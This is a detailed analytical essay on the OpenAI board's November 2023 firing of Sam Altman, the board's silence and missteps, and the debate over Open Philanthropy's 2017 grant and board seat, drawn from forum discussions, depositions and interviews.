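On 18 November titotal pointed out that boards rarely accuse a departing chief executive of anything in public, and usually talk about a difference of vision instead. titotal thought the directors either had a clear-cut case or had mishandled the situation, because they would have to defend the accusation to staff and Microsoft even if they never explained it to the public. By the next day another user, Sharmake, had decided that the directors "probably didn't give enough evidence to justify their excoriating statement".

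Lukas_Gloor had already suggested, in the same thread, why the evidence might be hard to give. Altman might have kept reassuring the more safety-minded people at OpenAI that he would take precautions later, and then never taken them, until they stopped believing him. In that case, there might have been no single outrageous lie. Lukas_Gloor thought that firing someone for this could be entirely justified, but that the chief executive could always answer that he had been about to act. Toner described much the same difficulty six months later.

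This explains why the directors had trouble making their case, but it is also a reason they should have chosen blander words. By accusing Altman of a lack of candour, they invited requests for proof and had none to show.

The directors did have a specific incident to point to. Sutskever's 2025 deposition shows that they knew before the vote about Altman's conversation with Murati over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. His memo to them had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", which referred to Jason Kwon and the Deployment Safety Board. Kwon could have confirmed or denied the incident.

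Nobody seems to have asked Kwon before the vote. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Kwon, did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, and had relied on Murati's word. He said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation". Secrecy was part of the problem, because the directors could not check their best examples without telling more people, and they could hardly publish examples they had not checked. But the need for secrecy ended on Friday afternoon, and they could have called Kwon that evening.

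Joshua Achiam had some sympathy for the decision to fire Altman but was less forgiving of how the board carried it out. He argued that even if the firing was right, the directors owed everyone with a stake in the company a clear and convincing explanation.

### The interim chief executive

The directors named Murati as interim chief executive in the document they signed on 16 November, and by Sunday night they were replacing her. The staff letter listed this among its grievances. People on the forums gave it less attention at the time, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew how much Murati had contributed to the case against Altman.

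That contribution is the best defence of choosing Murati. She had given Sutskever his screenshots and had been complaining for a long time. Field describes a September 2022 document, apparently shared with Altman, in which she wrote that constant panic around projects and people was producing chaos. The directors could reasonably have expected her to stand by them. Toner testified that she was instead "strikingly unsupportive" and showed no interest in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the firing. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought she was waiting to see which way things would go, and did not grasp that her own support would have legitimised the decision.

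Murati answered in June 2026 at a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report, she repeated her warning from the trial about the company falling apart and said she had been clear throughout that her job was to provide continuity.

The two accounts are compatible. Murati had complained about how Altman managed her, and she said in her deposition that her concerns were "completely management related". Someone can want a boss to behave better without wanting to replace him in the middle of a revolt. The directors could have asked her before they signed whether she wanted his job. The argument for secrecy is weak here, because she already knew much of what they knew and had kept her conversations with them private. They told her on the Thursday night, when it was too late to choose anyone else. They found Shear in two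 days, and most accounts on the forums considered him a good choice in the circumstances.

### Silence while Altman's side talked

Even sympathetic readers found the board's handling of the firing the hardest failure to excuse. On 20 November JWS wrote that the manner of the firing had led people to assume there would be another revelation, "and then it just hasn't" come. In a later EA Forum thread, a commenter who had talked to a couple of OpenAI employees was convinced that their frustration was sincere and that they had been as much in the dark as everyone else. The commenter added that companies often say little when a chief executive leaves, but usually because both sides have agreed to save face, whereas a board that fires someone suddenly and against his will needs its reasons ready, at least for the employees.

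Ben Pace, a long-standing LessWrong user, gave the fullest explanation of why no statement came. He began with how little the four directors knew one another. Most boards meet a few times a year for a couple of hours, and only Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Pace thought Toner and McCauley might have spent more than 50 hours together, but he would have bet at even odds that no other pair had spent more than ten.

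Pace next supposed that the board members had made the decision within a couple of days, which would have left no time to write an explanation beforehand. After the announcement, four near-strangers had to deal with an uproar and find a new chief executive while making every decision together. Pace argued that in such a group, each member pushes back when another tries to act alone, so nobody speaks for the rest. A text that all four can accept takes many rounds of drafting, and they were busy with the crisis, so they published nothing. He suspected that most of their decisions after the firing were worse than any one of them would have made alone.

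Pace also drew some consequences from his account that others could check. It would explain why Sutskever publicly expressed regret only on his own behalf. It would also explain why things improved when Shear arrived, because Shear was the first person all four directors had to reach agreement with, and he could demand specific things by a specific time. If Pace was right, the directors would probably explain themselves once they had time to agree on the wording. He admitted that the whole account might be false.

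The evidence since then supports some of his steps better than others. The first step fits Sutskever's testimony that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings. But later accounts contradict the idea that the board made its decision in a couple of days. Toner said on the podcast that the four had talked it over "very intensively" for several weeks, and Sutskever, according to Bloomberg Government, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Sutskever did call the process "rushed", so the last stage may have been hurried, but the directors had already had weeks to draft a statement. Zvi raised this objection after Toner's interview, arguing that since they had gone all that time without a leak, they could have written clear explanations and asked the complaining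 executives for statements on the record.

The step about consensus needs changing too, because the directors agreed on wording twice, in Friday's announcement and in Sunday's memo, which all four signed. The need for agreement didn't stop them from writing, but it may have kept both texts general, since all four would have had to accept each specific example. After Friday they could presumably have outvoted one dissenter, but everyone would have seen from a statement without Sutskever's name that the board was splitting. Only two of the four, Toner and McCauley, wrote the explanation that eventually appeared in The Economist in 2024.

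Another explanation is that the directors were following the advice of cautious lawyers. Two EA Forum commenters favoured it, and one compared the directors to the university presidents whose legally careful answers to Congress in December 2023 had gone badly. There is some support for this. The directors' legal team knew about the plan in advance. Toner spoke briefly to the Wall Street Journal in December 2023, saying the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", and according to Fortune (2023) she accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman. The host of The TED AI Show said that Toner "was advised to keep mum" during the internal investigation. Legal advice may well explain the months of silence after the crisis. It explains the five days of the crisis less well, because the riskiest thing the directors published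 was the accusation in their first announcement, which a cautious lawyer would have wanted removed.

Others blamed inexperience. Sharmake guessed this on 19 November. Sutskever gave the same explanation in his deposition when OpenAI's lawyer asked why the process had been rushed, answering that the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Pace also thought that three of the four directors did not understand how the top of a multi-billion-dollar company works. D'Angelo is presumably the exception, as a former chief technology officer of Facebook who also sat on the board of Asana, a software company. Inexperience is probably part of the explanation, but it accounts for every mistake on the list, so it doesn't explain why the directors were worse at communicating than at, say, finding Shear.

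A third group suspected that the board was keeping a secret. Jelle Donders wrote on 20 November that the silence might involve crucial information that outsiders lacked, and soon afterwards a rumour spread that staff had written to the board about a research breakthrough called Q*. One EA Forum commenter gave a good answer to all such theories, that the directors could have said there was a secret without revealing it. OpenAI's staff were used to the idea that some information is dangerous to publish. Toner called the Q* story "totally false" in *Helen Toner*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and said she was not withholding anything more shocking than what she had already told.

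She also said she was still holding back because former directors have a continuing duty of confidentiality, lawyers might compare her statements and make trouble over small discrepancies, and people had told her things in confidence. The last reason suggests that the board was keeping secret who had complained. The most persuasive examples came from Murati's screenshots, and Toner said that the executives had not felt comfortable coming forward earlier and that many people at OpenAI were afraid of Altman's retaliation. Publishing the examples would have exposed Murati, who was running the company that weekend and did not want her staff to know about her part. By Monday she and Sutskever had both signed the letter against the board, and the directors had lost their two witnesses. No director has publicly said that the board stayed silent to protect the people who complained, so this is an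 inference, but it fits what came out at the trial better than the idea of a hidden breakthrough does.

Toner's reason for the secrecy before the vote doesn't apply to the board's silence afterward. She feared that Altman would prevent the firing, but by the end of Friday afternoon it had already happened. The silence then helped him, because his supporters could describe the dispute as they liked.

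The directors did talk to some people in private, and it went badly. When OpenAI's executives told them in a meeting that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner made the remark about the mission that ended up in the staff letter. Sutskever recalled that she had put it even more directly than his paraphrase. If the board had prepared a written statement, she would not have had to improvise a reply.

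Explaining the reasons to employees might not have won over everyone. Early on Monday Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, and she still wanted him back. But Murati had known about most of those reasons for longer than the directors had, while the hundreds of employees who signed the letter had heard none of them.

### Whether the revolt was foreseeable

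Fermi–Dirac Distribution accused the directors of being "unable to think even just two steps ahead", and cited Manifold's prices less than a day and a half after the announcement. Bettors put the chance of Altman's return at 50 per cent and the chance that he would start another AI company at 38 per cent.

For the board to succeed cleanly, Altman had to neither come back nor start a company. The betting prices implied that the chance of this was between 12 per cent, if the two outcomes excluded each other, and 50 per cent, if he came back in every case where he started a company.

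These prices don't show what the directors could have predicted on the Thursday when they signed. Manifold's users bet with play money, and by Saturday night they could read newspaper reports that Altman might return by pressing the board to resign. The bets were also about Altman, not the staff, and hardly anyone would have predicted that 97 per cent of the staff would sign a letter. A forecast made on the Thursday would have put the chance of Altman's return well below 50 per cent.

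It shouldn't have been close to zero, though. Much of what moved the bettors was already true on Thursday. Altman was among the best-connected people in Silicon Valley, OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers, and a share sale was about to make many employees rich. The journalist Kara Swisher was betting within hours that he would have a new company by Monday. Toner's own explanation of the revolt counts against her. She said some employees signed because of the coming share sale, others signed because they loved their teams, and those with terrible experiences of Altman were too frightened to speak up. The directors knew about the sale, and the executives had already told them about the fear.

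Toner also said staff heard they had only two choices: bring Altman back at once with a board he had picked, or watch the company die. Neither happened, so the choice was false, and she is right that it shaped the vote. But the directors were best placed to offer a third choice. Zvi thought staff soon also signed to protect themselves, because everyone could see who had signed the letter, and Altman looked likely to return and remember who had held out.

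A defender could accept the forecast and still approve of the firing. Greg_Colbourn replied to Fermi–Dirac Distribution that even if Altman started a rival company, the disruption might delay dangerous AI by a few months. But the directors were not aiming for a delay. WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilise OpenAI. A board that saw even a one-in-five chance of a serious fight would have had good reason to spend an afternoon preparing for it.

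### What four votes could have done instead

Zvi had written that the board could either fire Altman or watch him finish taking over the company. A LessWrong commenter, who claimed no expertise in corporate politics, replied that this made no sense. The commenter argued that if four of the six directors were willing to fire Altman on the spot, he was not about to take control, and that the four could have used their votes in plenty of other ways, several of which the commenter listed.

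| Option | Could four votes have carried it? | Would it have survived Altman's response? |
|---|---|---|
| Take Altman off the board but keep him as chief executive | Yes, the same four votes removed him on 17 November | Possibly, since he later took the job back without a seat |
| Take Brockman off the board | Yes, for the same reason | Possibly, though Brockman might have quit, as he did |
| Add directors who shared the majority's view | Only if the four agreed on names, which the board had failed to do for months | The best chance, because no single director could then have tipped the balance |
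| Change how the board chose its members | Probably, if its rules allowed it | Doubtful if it took long, since Altman could have lobbied against it |
| Back Toner publicly and demand a plan to match Anthropic on safety | Probably not | Unlikely, since he could have agreed and then done little |
| Ask for changes to Altman's pay, so that he had no reason to rush | Probably | It would have changed little, since he said he held no equity |

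The replies on LessWrong mostly disputed that there was a stable majority at all. One commenter argued that the board was never really split four to two. In this account, Altman and Brockman were one pair, Toner and McCauley were another, and D'Angelo and Sutskever were each on their own, until the last four briefly came together. Sutskever's deposition gives this surprisingly strong support. He said he had found Toner's paper "a strange thing for her to do" and close to obviously inappropriate, and that at one point he had expressed support for removing her from the board, so he is very unlikely to have voted to praise the paper in public. The four directors agreed that Altman should go, but they may have agreed on little else.

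Another reply was that a board has no day-to-day control, so if the chief executive ignores its instructions, its only real option is to replace him, and that a public complaint it doesn't intend to follow up makes it look weak. This is a good argument against the last two options in the table, but a weaker one against changes to the board itself, which Altman would not have had to carry out. One LessWrong user suggested filling the empty seats with sympathetic directors and leaving Altman in his job. The reply was that he would have taken this as a vote of no confidence and fought back, making the arrangement unstable.

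He probably would have fought, but from a weaker position. If the four had taken Altman and Brockman off the board in one meeting and filled some of the seats in the next, after secretly agreeing on the names during the weeks they spent discussing whether to fire him, Altman would still have been running OpenAI. To rally the staff, he would have had to threaten to leave over a board seat, with the share sale due and nobody having publicly called him dishonest. Microsoft would have had less reason to draw up papers for a new company. The result would have been much like the deal of 21 November, except that Toner and McCauley would have kept their seats. Altman did regain his seat in March 2024, but from a new board formed as a result of the crisis.

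The plan has two weaknesses. First, Sutskever might have deserted the others over this as he did over the firing, which would have left the board split two to one, with D'Angelo in the middle, until new directors arrived. Second, the directors' main complaint was about what Altman told them. Toner said he was their main source of information about the company, and that they had already spent some time trying to set up better structures and processes. Taking away his vote would have protected their seats without making him more truthful. When Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever what action he had thought appropriate at the time, he answered "Termination".

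## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant and the board seat that came with it

Toner had a vote in November 2023 largely because of a deal Open Philanthropy made with OpenAI six years earlier. Some of the post-mortems treat that deal as the original mistake, on the grounds that a funder worried about an AI catastrophe gave $30 million to an organisation building the technology and got a board seat that proved useless in the crisis.

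### The terms

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasoning for recommending $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join the board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

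Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to get the board seat. It expected the partnership to do more good than the money, and wanted to be close to any organisation outside academia and government that was trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, best fitted that description. It argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. It also thought nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so it preferred a position from which it could react to many possible futures over a project designed for one.

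Much of this has held up. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six years later and became about as important as Open Philanthropy had guessed. The plans for using the seat were less substantial. Karnofsky intended to visit roughly once a week and argue for three things: research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's work as mostly advancing the state of the art, so OpenAI could have satisfied the third by continuing its existing work.

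In its write-up, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether the $30 million might help OpenAI build dangerous systems sooner. It did write that general support for OpenAI was "likely beneficial on its own". A LessWrong reader later took this to mean that Open Philanthropy was either happy for OpenAI to go faster or being polite to a grantee.

Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had consulted its technical advisers about the grant and had relied heavily on them in deciding which organisations led the field. It was frank about the conflict of interest, but it did not explain whether Amodei and Christiano had taken part or what anyone had done about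 the conflict.

### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky served on the board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), staying on after the three-year grant ended. He left because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping her brother start Anthropic, which would compete with OpenAI. OpenAI does not seem to have announced his departure. Loeber found in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that Karnofsky's name disappeared from the list of directors on OpenAI's website, and Toner's appeared, between October and November 2021.

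OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on 8 September. The announcement mentioned her earlier work at Open Philanthropy but did not present her as Karnofsky's successor or as anyone's representative. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her, because of their shared history and because his seat had looked permanent. The encyclopedia article *Helen Toner* states that Karnofsky invited her to replace him. He probably did, but suggesting a successor is different from having the right to appoint one, and the other directors presumably had to agree.

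By 2023 Open Philanthropy almost certainly had no formal claim to the seat. Its published terms named Karnofsky, covered three years and included nothing about his successor. When OpenAI announced new directors in March 2024, an EA Forum user asked what had happened to the Open Philanthropy seat. One user replied that the arrangement had never bound later boards and had lasted only as long as the sitting directors allowed. Another replied that there had been no formal seat since Karnofsky left. These users were outsiders, and neither Open Philanthropy nor OpenAI seems to have published the contract. But when Toner resigned, nobody appears to have argued that Open Philanthropy was entitled to name her replacement.

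Toner still had an informal connection to Open Philanthropy, her former employer, because CSET, where she worked, had started with a five-year, $55 million grant from it. Open Philanthropy therefore had good reason to expect that she would share its concerns, but no power to direct her. It is fair to hold Open Philanthropy responsible for the decision to seek a seat, and perhaps Karnofsky for the choice of Toner, but not to hold either responsible for how she voted.

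One LessWrong commenter thought the price still looked reasonable and that the mistake was losing the seat. By their count, people concerned with AI safety made up about half the board at the start of 2023, and a year later there were none. The commenter was surprised that nobody had made it a higher priority to keep what was probably one of the movement's most important assets. This is a fair criticism of the people who cared about the seat, but by then Open Philanthropy had little leverage to keep it. The directors spent much of 2023 unable to agree on who should fill the vacancies.

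### What OpenAI would have done without the money

The most serious charge against the grant is that it sped up OpenAI, and with it the whole race to build powerful AI. Judging this requires estimating what would have happened without the grant.

The best-informed estimate came in reply to an EA Forum user who asked how Open Philanthropy had used its influence on the board. The writer was probably Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune has funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The writer had reread messages from 2016, discussed the matter with Karnofsky and served on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, and also remembered Altman's attitude at the time. Very few people fit these details, though they don't prove that it was Moskovitz.

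The writer gave "effectively 0%" to the possibility that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant. That estimate is of little use, since OpenAI had started in 2015, more than a year before it got the grant. More usefully, the writer guessed that without the grant OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, or that its first donors might have given more. The writer hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down, and was sceptical that it had sped them up.

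Another user answered that critics usually imagine an OpenAI that moves more slowly because it has less money or has to accept worse terms from investors, rather than a world without OpenAI. This user also thought a board seat was a lot to give up, and wondered why OpenAI would have done so if it could have raised money on better terms. The first writer replied that young organisations routinely give seats to their major backers, and that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join with "no worries if not". Open Philanthropy's own account differs slightly in that its side proposed the partnership, but OpenAI doesn't seem desperate for the money in either version.

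A third participant in the exchange argued that frontier research depends partly on luck, and that money buys more chances. The user imagined OpenAI drawing balls from an urn, where a winning ball stands for a very impressive model. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of winning, so an extra $30 million pays for 30 more draws. The user conceded that the gain must be small if OpenAI had access to far more money than that.

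| Other money OpenAI could spend | Chance of a winning ball without the grant | Chance with the grant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 26 points |
| $30 million | 26% | 45% | 19 points |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% | about 10 points |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 points |

The writer, probably Moskovitz, thought the analogy was bad. OpenAI needed only to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going. It did not need to have a model good enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft before its money ran out. The writer recalled that Vicarious had been a pure research lab for most of its life and had raised money whenever an investor got excited about its story and saw some modest progress. The writer added that OpenAI's original funders had promised up to $1 billion, which OpenAI could in theory draw on.

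When the grant was new, a LessWrong reader warned that nobody was obliged to keep the $1 billion pledge to OpenAI, and passed on a rough estimate by Gwern that OpenAI cost about $9 million a year to run. Later evidence supports the warning. Musk, the best known of the original backers, donated $38 million in total, according to OPB, so Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly four-fifths as large. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in 2026 that Musk had stopped donating $5 million a quarter during talks about the organisation's future. In its own history of the quarrel, OpenAI dates this to late 2017 and says Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations in the meantime. Both accounts come from OpenAI's side of a lawsuit, but they make its finances look shakier than a $1 billion pledge suggests.

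Gwern probably underestimated OpenAI's costs. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that. Musk had been giving twice as much, and once he stopped, the grant must have been among the few large sums OpenAI could count on.

The episode also supports the other side. When OpenAI lost a source of money twice the size of Open Philanthropy's, another rich backer stepped in. He or someone else would probably have given another $10 million. If Open Philanthropy had refused the grant, OpenAI would therefore most likely have had tighter budgets for some months and turned to private investors earlier, which could have left it moving faster by 2019. Microsoft's later investment of more than $10 billion was over 300 times the size of the grant.

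### Trading speed against safety

If faster AI development is dangerous enough, even a small acceleration could outweigh the grant's benefits. In a 2023 EA Forum thread, a critic objected that neither Open Philanthropy's write-up nor a commenter who had defended the grant mentioned this danger. The critic thought that contributing even 0.001 per cent to the AI race might make the grant strongly harmful.

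One commenter replied that if the grant made the race 0.001 per cent faster but also made OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, it would be an amazingly good trade. On those figures, the gain in focus is 5,000 times the gain in speed, so the grant does more good than harm as long as a percentage point of extra speed does less than 5,000 times as much harm as a percentage point of extra focus does good. Someone who thinks a point of speed is a hundred times as bad as a point of focus is good should still approve of the grant.

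The critic liked the argument but guessed that a speed-up of 0.1 per cent would do more harm than the extra focus did good, and admitted that a decent counterargument could reverse this view. At 0.1 per cent the threshold falls from 5,000 to 50, so the critic was in effect guessing that *H* is more than 50 times *B*. Another comment put the speed-up at "way, way more than 0.001%". At 1 per cent the threshold would be 5, and many people who fear an AI catastrophe would reject the trade.

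The 5 per cent was also invented, and it is harder to check than the speed-up. OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would devote 20 per cent of its computing power to alignment over four years, and one commenter thought this alone justified the grant. Another replied that OpenAI meant 20 per cent of its 2023 computing power, and that the amount used for training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the 2027 total would be more than 300 times the 2023 total, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.07 per cent of the 2027 total. Nobody in the thread could connect the announcement to Karnofsky, who had left the board almost two years earlier.

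Evidence of what Karnofsky achieved as a director comes mostly from personal recollections. The commenter who was probably Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Another user remembered someone named Ajeya, presumably Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to positive changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. Such changes may well have happened, but critics are entitled to discount benefits that nobody can describe, especially when the people vouching for them worked for Open Philanthropy or funded it.

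One commenter in the thread thought the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, but said its main downside was that it implicitly endorsed OpenAI and so drew effective altruists to work there. A later commenter called the money "pretty unimportant" compared with this labour, and estimated that people with effective altruist motives at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. This commenter acknowledged that the estimate was higher than most people's and that most of these employees would have been at OpenAI without the grant.

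The critic replied that such an effect would make the grant even worse, which is true only to the extent that the grant caused the hiring. If, for illustration, the grant was responsible for 1 per cent of the effect, it would have brought powerful AI forward by between two and eleven days. In a ten-year race, that is a speed-up of roughly 0.05 to 0.3 per cent, which lowers the threshold in the earlier example to between 100 and 17. Even a very small share of the labour effect would therefore be a much bigger harm than the 0.001 per cent that started the argument.

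The best-known effective altruist recruits are poor evidence that the grant caused the hiring, because Amodei and Christiano were already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made the grant. Christiano went on to do foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He didn't need Open Philanthropy's endorsement to take the job, though less senior people may have needed it more. The endorsement probably mattered more than the money. Whether effective altruists should have worked at OpenAI at all is a wider question.

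### Whether the people behind the grant should lose their influence

In May 2024, Stephen Fowler argued on LessWrong that anyone involved in recommending the grant "shouldn't be allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future". He named Karnofsky and Christiano. He also wanted objective third parties to re-examine potentially every major decision they had taken part in.

Fowler's first premise was that OpenAI was clearly not giving safety enough priority over making its models more capable. The second was that this had been the default outcome, since people and companies rarely turn down huge profits and power. The third was that decision makers who suffer no repercussions for terrible decisions have no personal stake in them.

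Most of the people who replied didn't dispute the first premise, but that premise alone doesn't count against the grant. Buck, another LessWrong user, quoted Open Philanthropy's statement that the case for the grant rested on the partnership, and pointed out that OpenAI being bad would not be enough to show that the grant was bad. Fowler agreed that Open Philanthropy had not been trying to accelerate OpenAI.

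Fowler needed the second premise to show that the grantmakers should have known better in 2017. One commenter objected that OpenAI wasn't a private company then. Another replied that a small group of private citizens still controlled it without any political accountability, and that its nonprofit status had given way as soon as it became inconvenient. Fowler defended the premise more narrowly, writing that anyone giving large sums to people whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence should be exceptionally cautious, because those people will have unusually strong incentives to break their promises.

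OpenAI's history since then mostly supports Fowler. But his premise can also be used to defend the grant. If an AI company will neglect safety unless somebody stops it, a vote on its board is worth more than a vote at a company that would behave well anyway. Fowler also has to show that one seat had little chance of preventing that neglect, and that Open Philanthropy could have known this.

When Buck pressed him, Fowler listed his reasons for thinking the grant was bad. The seat seemed to have had an underwhelming effect on governance, since the board could not remove Altman. The partnership let OpenAI look safer than it was and, from what he had seen at conferences and on job boards, led people to work there. The grant might also have sped up AI. By his rough figures, the money could instead have funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a much older organisation concerned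 with AI risk, for about a decade at its 2017 budget, or bought a Super Bowl advertisement about AI safety every year for three to five years.

Buck responded to the first of these reasons. He argued that when the board fired Altman, bettors on prediction markets thought Altman might well stay out, and that if he had, Fowler would not have called the seat's effect underwhelming. Buck added that any gamble can look stupid if it is judged only after it fails. Fowler said this slightly persuaded him, but he thought Open Philanthropy was close to OpenAI and knew far more than the average bettor.

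The prices were for a 2023 fight that nobody foresaw in 2017, so they can't show that the grant was wise. They do suggest that the seat gave its holder real power. If an ally of Altman had held Toner's seat, the directors would have split three to three and he would have kept his job that Friday. But Toner needed three other votes to remove him, and one of those came from Sutskever, who reversed his position on Monday.

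Commenters raised two objections to the third premise. One had never understood why punishment should make the difference, since many decision makers already believe that their own lives, and those of everyone they know, are at stake. Another doubted that any grantmaker weighs the chance that a large and diverse field will band together against them seven years later. Someone replied that people do think about how a decision will affect their reputation in their industry. That seems right, and it supports letting people's reputations fall when they judge badly, but it is a weak argument for shutting them out.

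Other readers objected to the remedy regardless of the grant's merits. One thought Fowler was looking for scapegoats and recommended the blameless postmortem, a practice that began in healthcare and aviation and that Google's engineers use. Investigators assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. They then look for why the information was wrong or incomplete. An inquiry into the grant would need Karnofsky's help, and he would have little reason to help people who had already condemned him.

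A critic replied that blameless postmortems work inside an institution, where a superior can order an investigation and act on the results. The critic asked who people like Karnofsky and Christiano are accountable to, and argued that Open Philanthropy had so much influence over alignment research, mainly through its money, that the community could not exclude its leaders even if it wanted to. The defender took this as a reason to ask for something more realistic, such as a public apology. The same commenter pointed out that Fowler's standard would also count against some of the grant's opponents, such as MIRI, which had done a great deal to interest people in artificial general intelligence and, by its own account, had failed to produce good alignment researchers.

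The question about accountability is the best one in the thread, because a blameless review is useful only if somebody conducts it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised something close to one, with informal reviews every year and a deeper review at the end of the three-year grant. It listed the questions it would ask, including whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risks from AI. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any answers. Publishing them, with confidential details removed, would do more for accountability than barring anyone from the field.

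Some readers worried about how harsh penalties would affect other funders. When one commenter called for everyone who had pushed for working with AI companies to retire, another asked whether people should be forced out whenever a decision ends badly. If so, leaders would avoid bets that are worth making but will probably fail. Philosophers and economists distinguish between judging a decision *ex ante*, by what people knew when they made it, and *ex post*, by how it turned out. A supporter of the harsher line replied that the strategy had obviously been doomed from the start, so the criticism was of the original decision and not of bad luck.

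In a further reply, a commenter pointed out that even a fair judgment of past decisions can have bad effects, because everyone can see a grant that went wrong but hardly anyone notices a good grant that a funder failed to make. If people punish only the mistakes they can see, a funder's safest course is to make small, respectable grants. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy was already too cautious and suggested, as a compromise, that people forgive a funder for wasting money in ways it can't easily justify, but not for funding something that was clearly likely to do harm.

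This rule is hard to apply to the OpenAI grant. If Karnofsky's board seat achieved nothing, the money was wasted and the funder deserves forgiveness. If the grant sped up a dangerous AI race, the funder's blame depends on whether anyone could have seen that coming.

### Whether anyone objected in 2017

One LessWrong commenter proposed testing Fowler's second premise by checking whether people predicted the outcome at the time, as they should have if it was predictable. The commenter was new to the field in 2017 and kept quiet, assuming that more experienced people had subtle reasons for what they were doing.

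Within weeks of the grant, the blogger Ben Hoffman (not Reid Hoffman, the OpenAI director) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) that the seat's low price, only 3 per cent of OpenAI's eventual endowment, was a problem and not the bargain some people thought it was. If OpenAI was not getting a meaningful amount of money, he reasoned, it must be getting something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

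In the comments, Hoffman argued that if the money was a small sum for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was mainly lending OpenAI its reputation, and if it was a large sum, Open Philanthropy was scaling up an organisation that he believed was making AI more dangerous. He also described how, a year later, someone deciding where to put resources would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as approval. If the other safety organisations Open Philanthropy funded had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems, the same person would take their silence for a consensus.

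Hoffman's argument included both of the harms that critics raised after 2023, the acceleration and the endorsement that made OpenAI a respectable place for effective altruists to work. The objections to his argument were also familiar. The commenter Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone connected to both organisations, doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another commenter, Kelsey, suggested that OpenAI might have much less in the bank than its backers had pledged, and that the grant could be a three-year trial which Open Philanthropy would extend if it went well. Hoffman thought most of the charitable explanations he had heard required Open Philanthropy to have misled the public about its reasons, and he preferred to judge it on the reasons it had given.

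His post is good evidence that the objection could already be made in 2017, but it doesn't show that the grant was an obvious mistake. He did not estimate how large either drawback was or weigh them against what Karnofsky might achieve, and he accepted that Karnofsky's time would probably improve OpenAI. He also did not predict that the board would lose a fight with its chief executive. He had noticed two drawbacks that a careful funder would have discussed. Open Philanthropy had not discussed them, writing only that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult".

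Fowler's second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form than he needed. Open Philanthropy overlooked, or chose not to address, a foreseeable danger, which is a reason to trust its judgment somewhat less on similar questions and to expect a better explanation next time. Another LessWrong commenter thought that leaders should leave if they had used their influence to make their opponents look stupid, but could stay if they had treated the decision as a close call and turned out to be wrong. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy tried to silence anyone over the grant, and it had told readers to expect further disagreements with OpenAI's leaders.

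### What the funder has said since

Patel (2023) asked Karnofsky about the grant in *Holden Karnofsky*, an interview dated 3 January 2023, ten months before the crisis. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal, but he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. In any case, he said, the grant was largely about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions.

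His conclusion is garbled in the transcript. He appears to say that he doesn't look back on the grant "as one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones", which contradicts itself if read literally. Most likely the "don't" is a slip or a transcription error and he meant that it was one of the better grants. Only that reading fits the contrast with "the worse ones" and his next sentence, which begins with "But" and admits that other things had not worked out. One EA Forum reader nevertheless came away thinking that he was very uncertain about the grant, but on either reading he did not call it a mistake.

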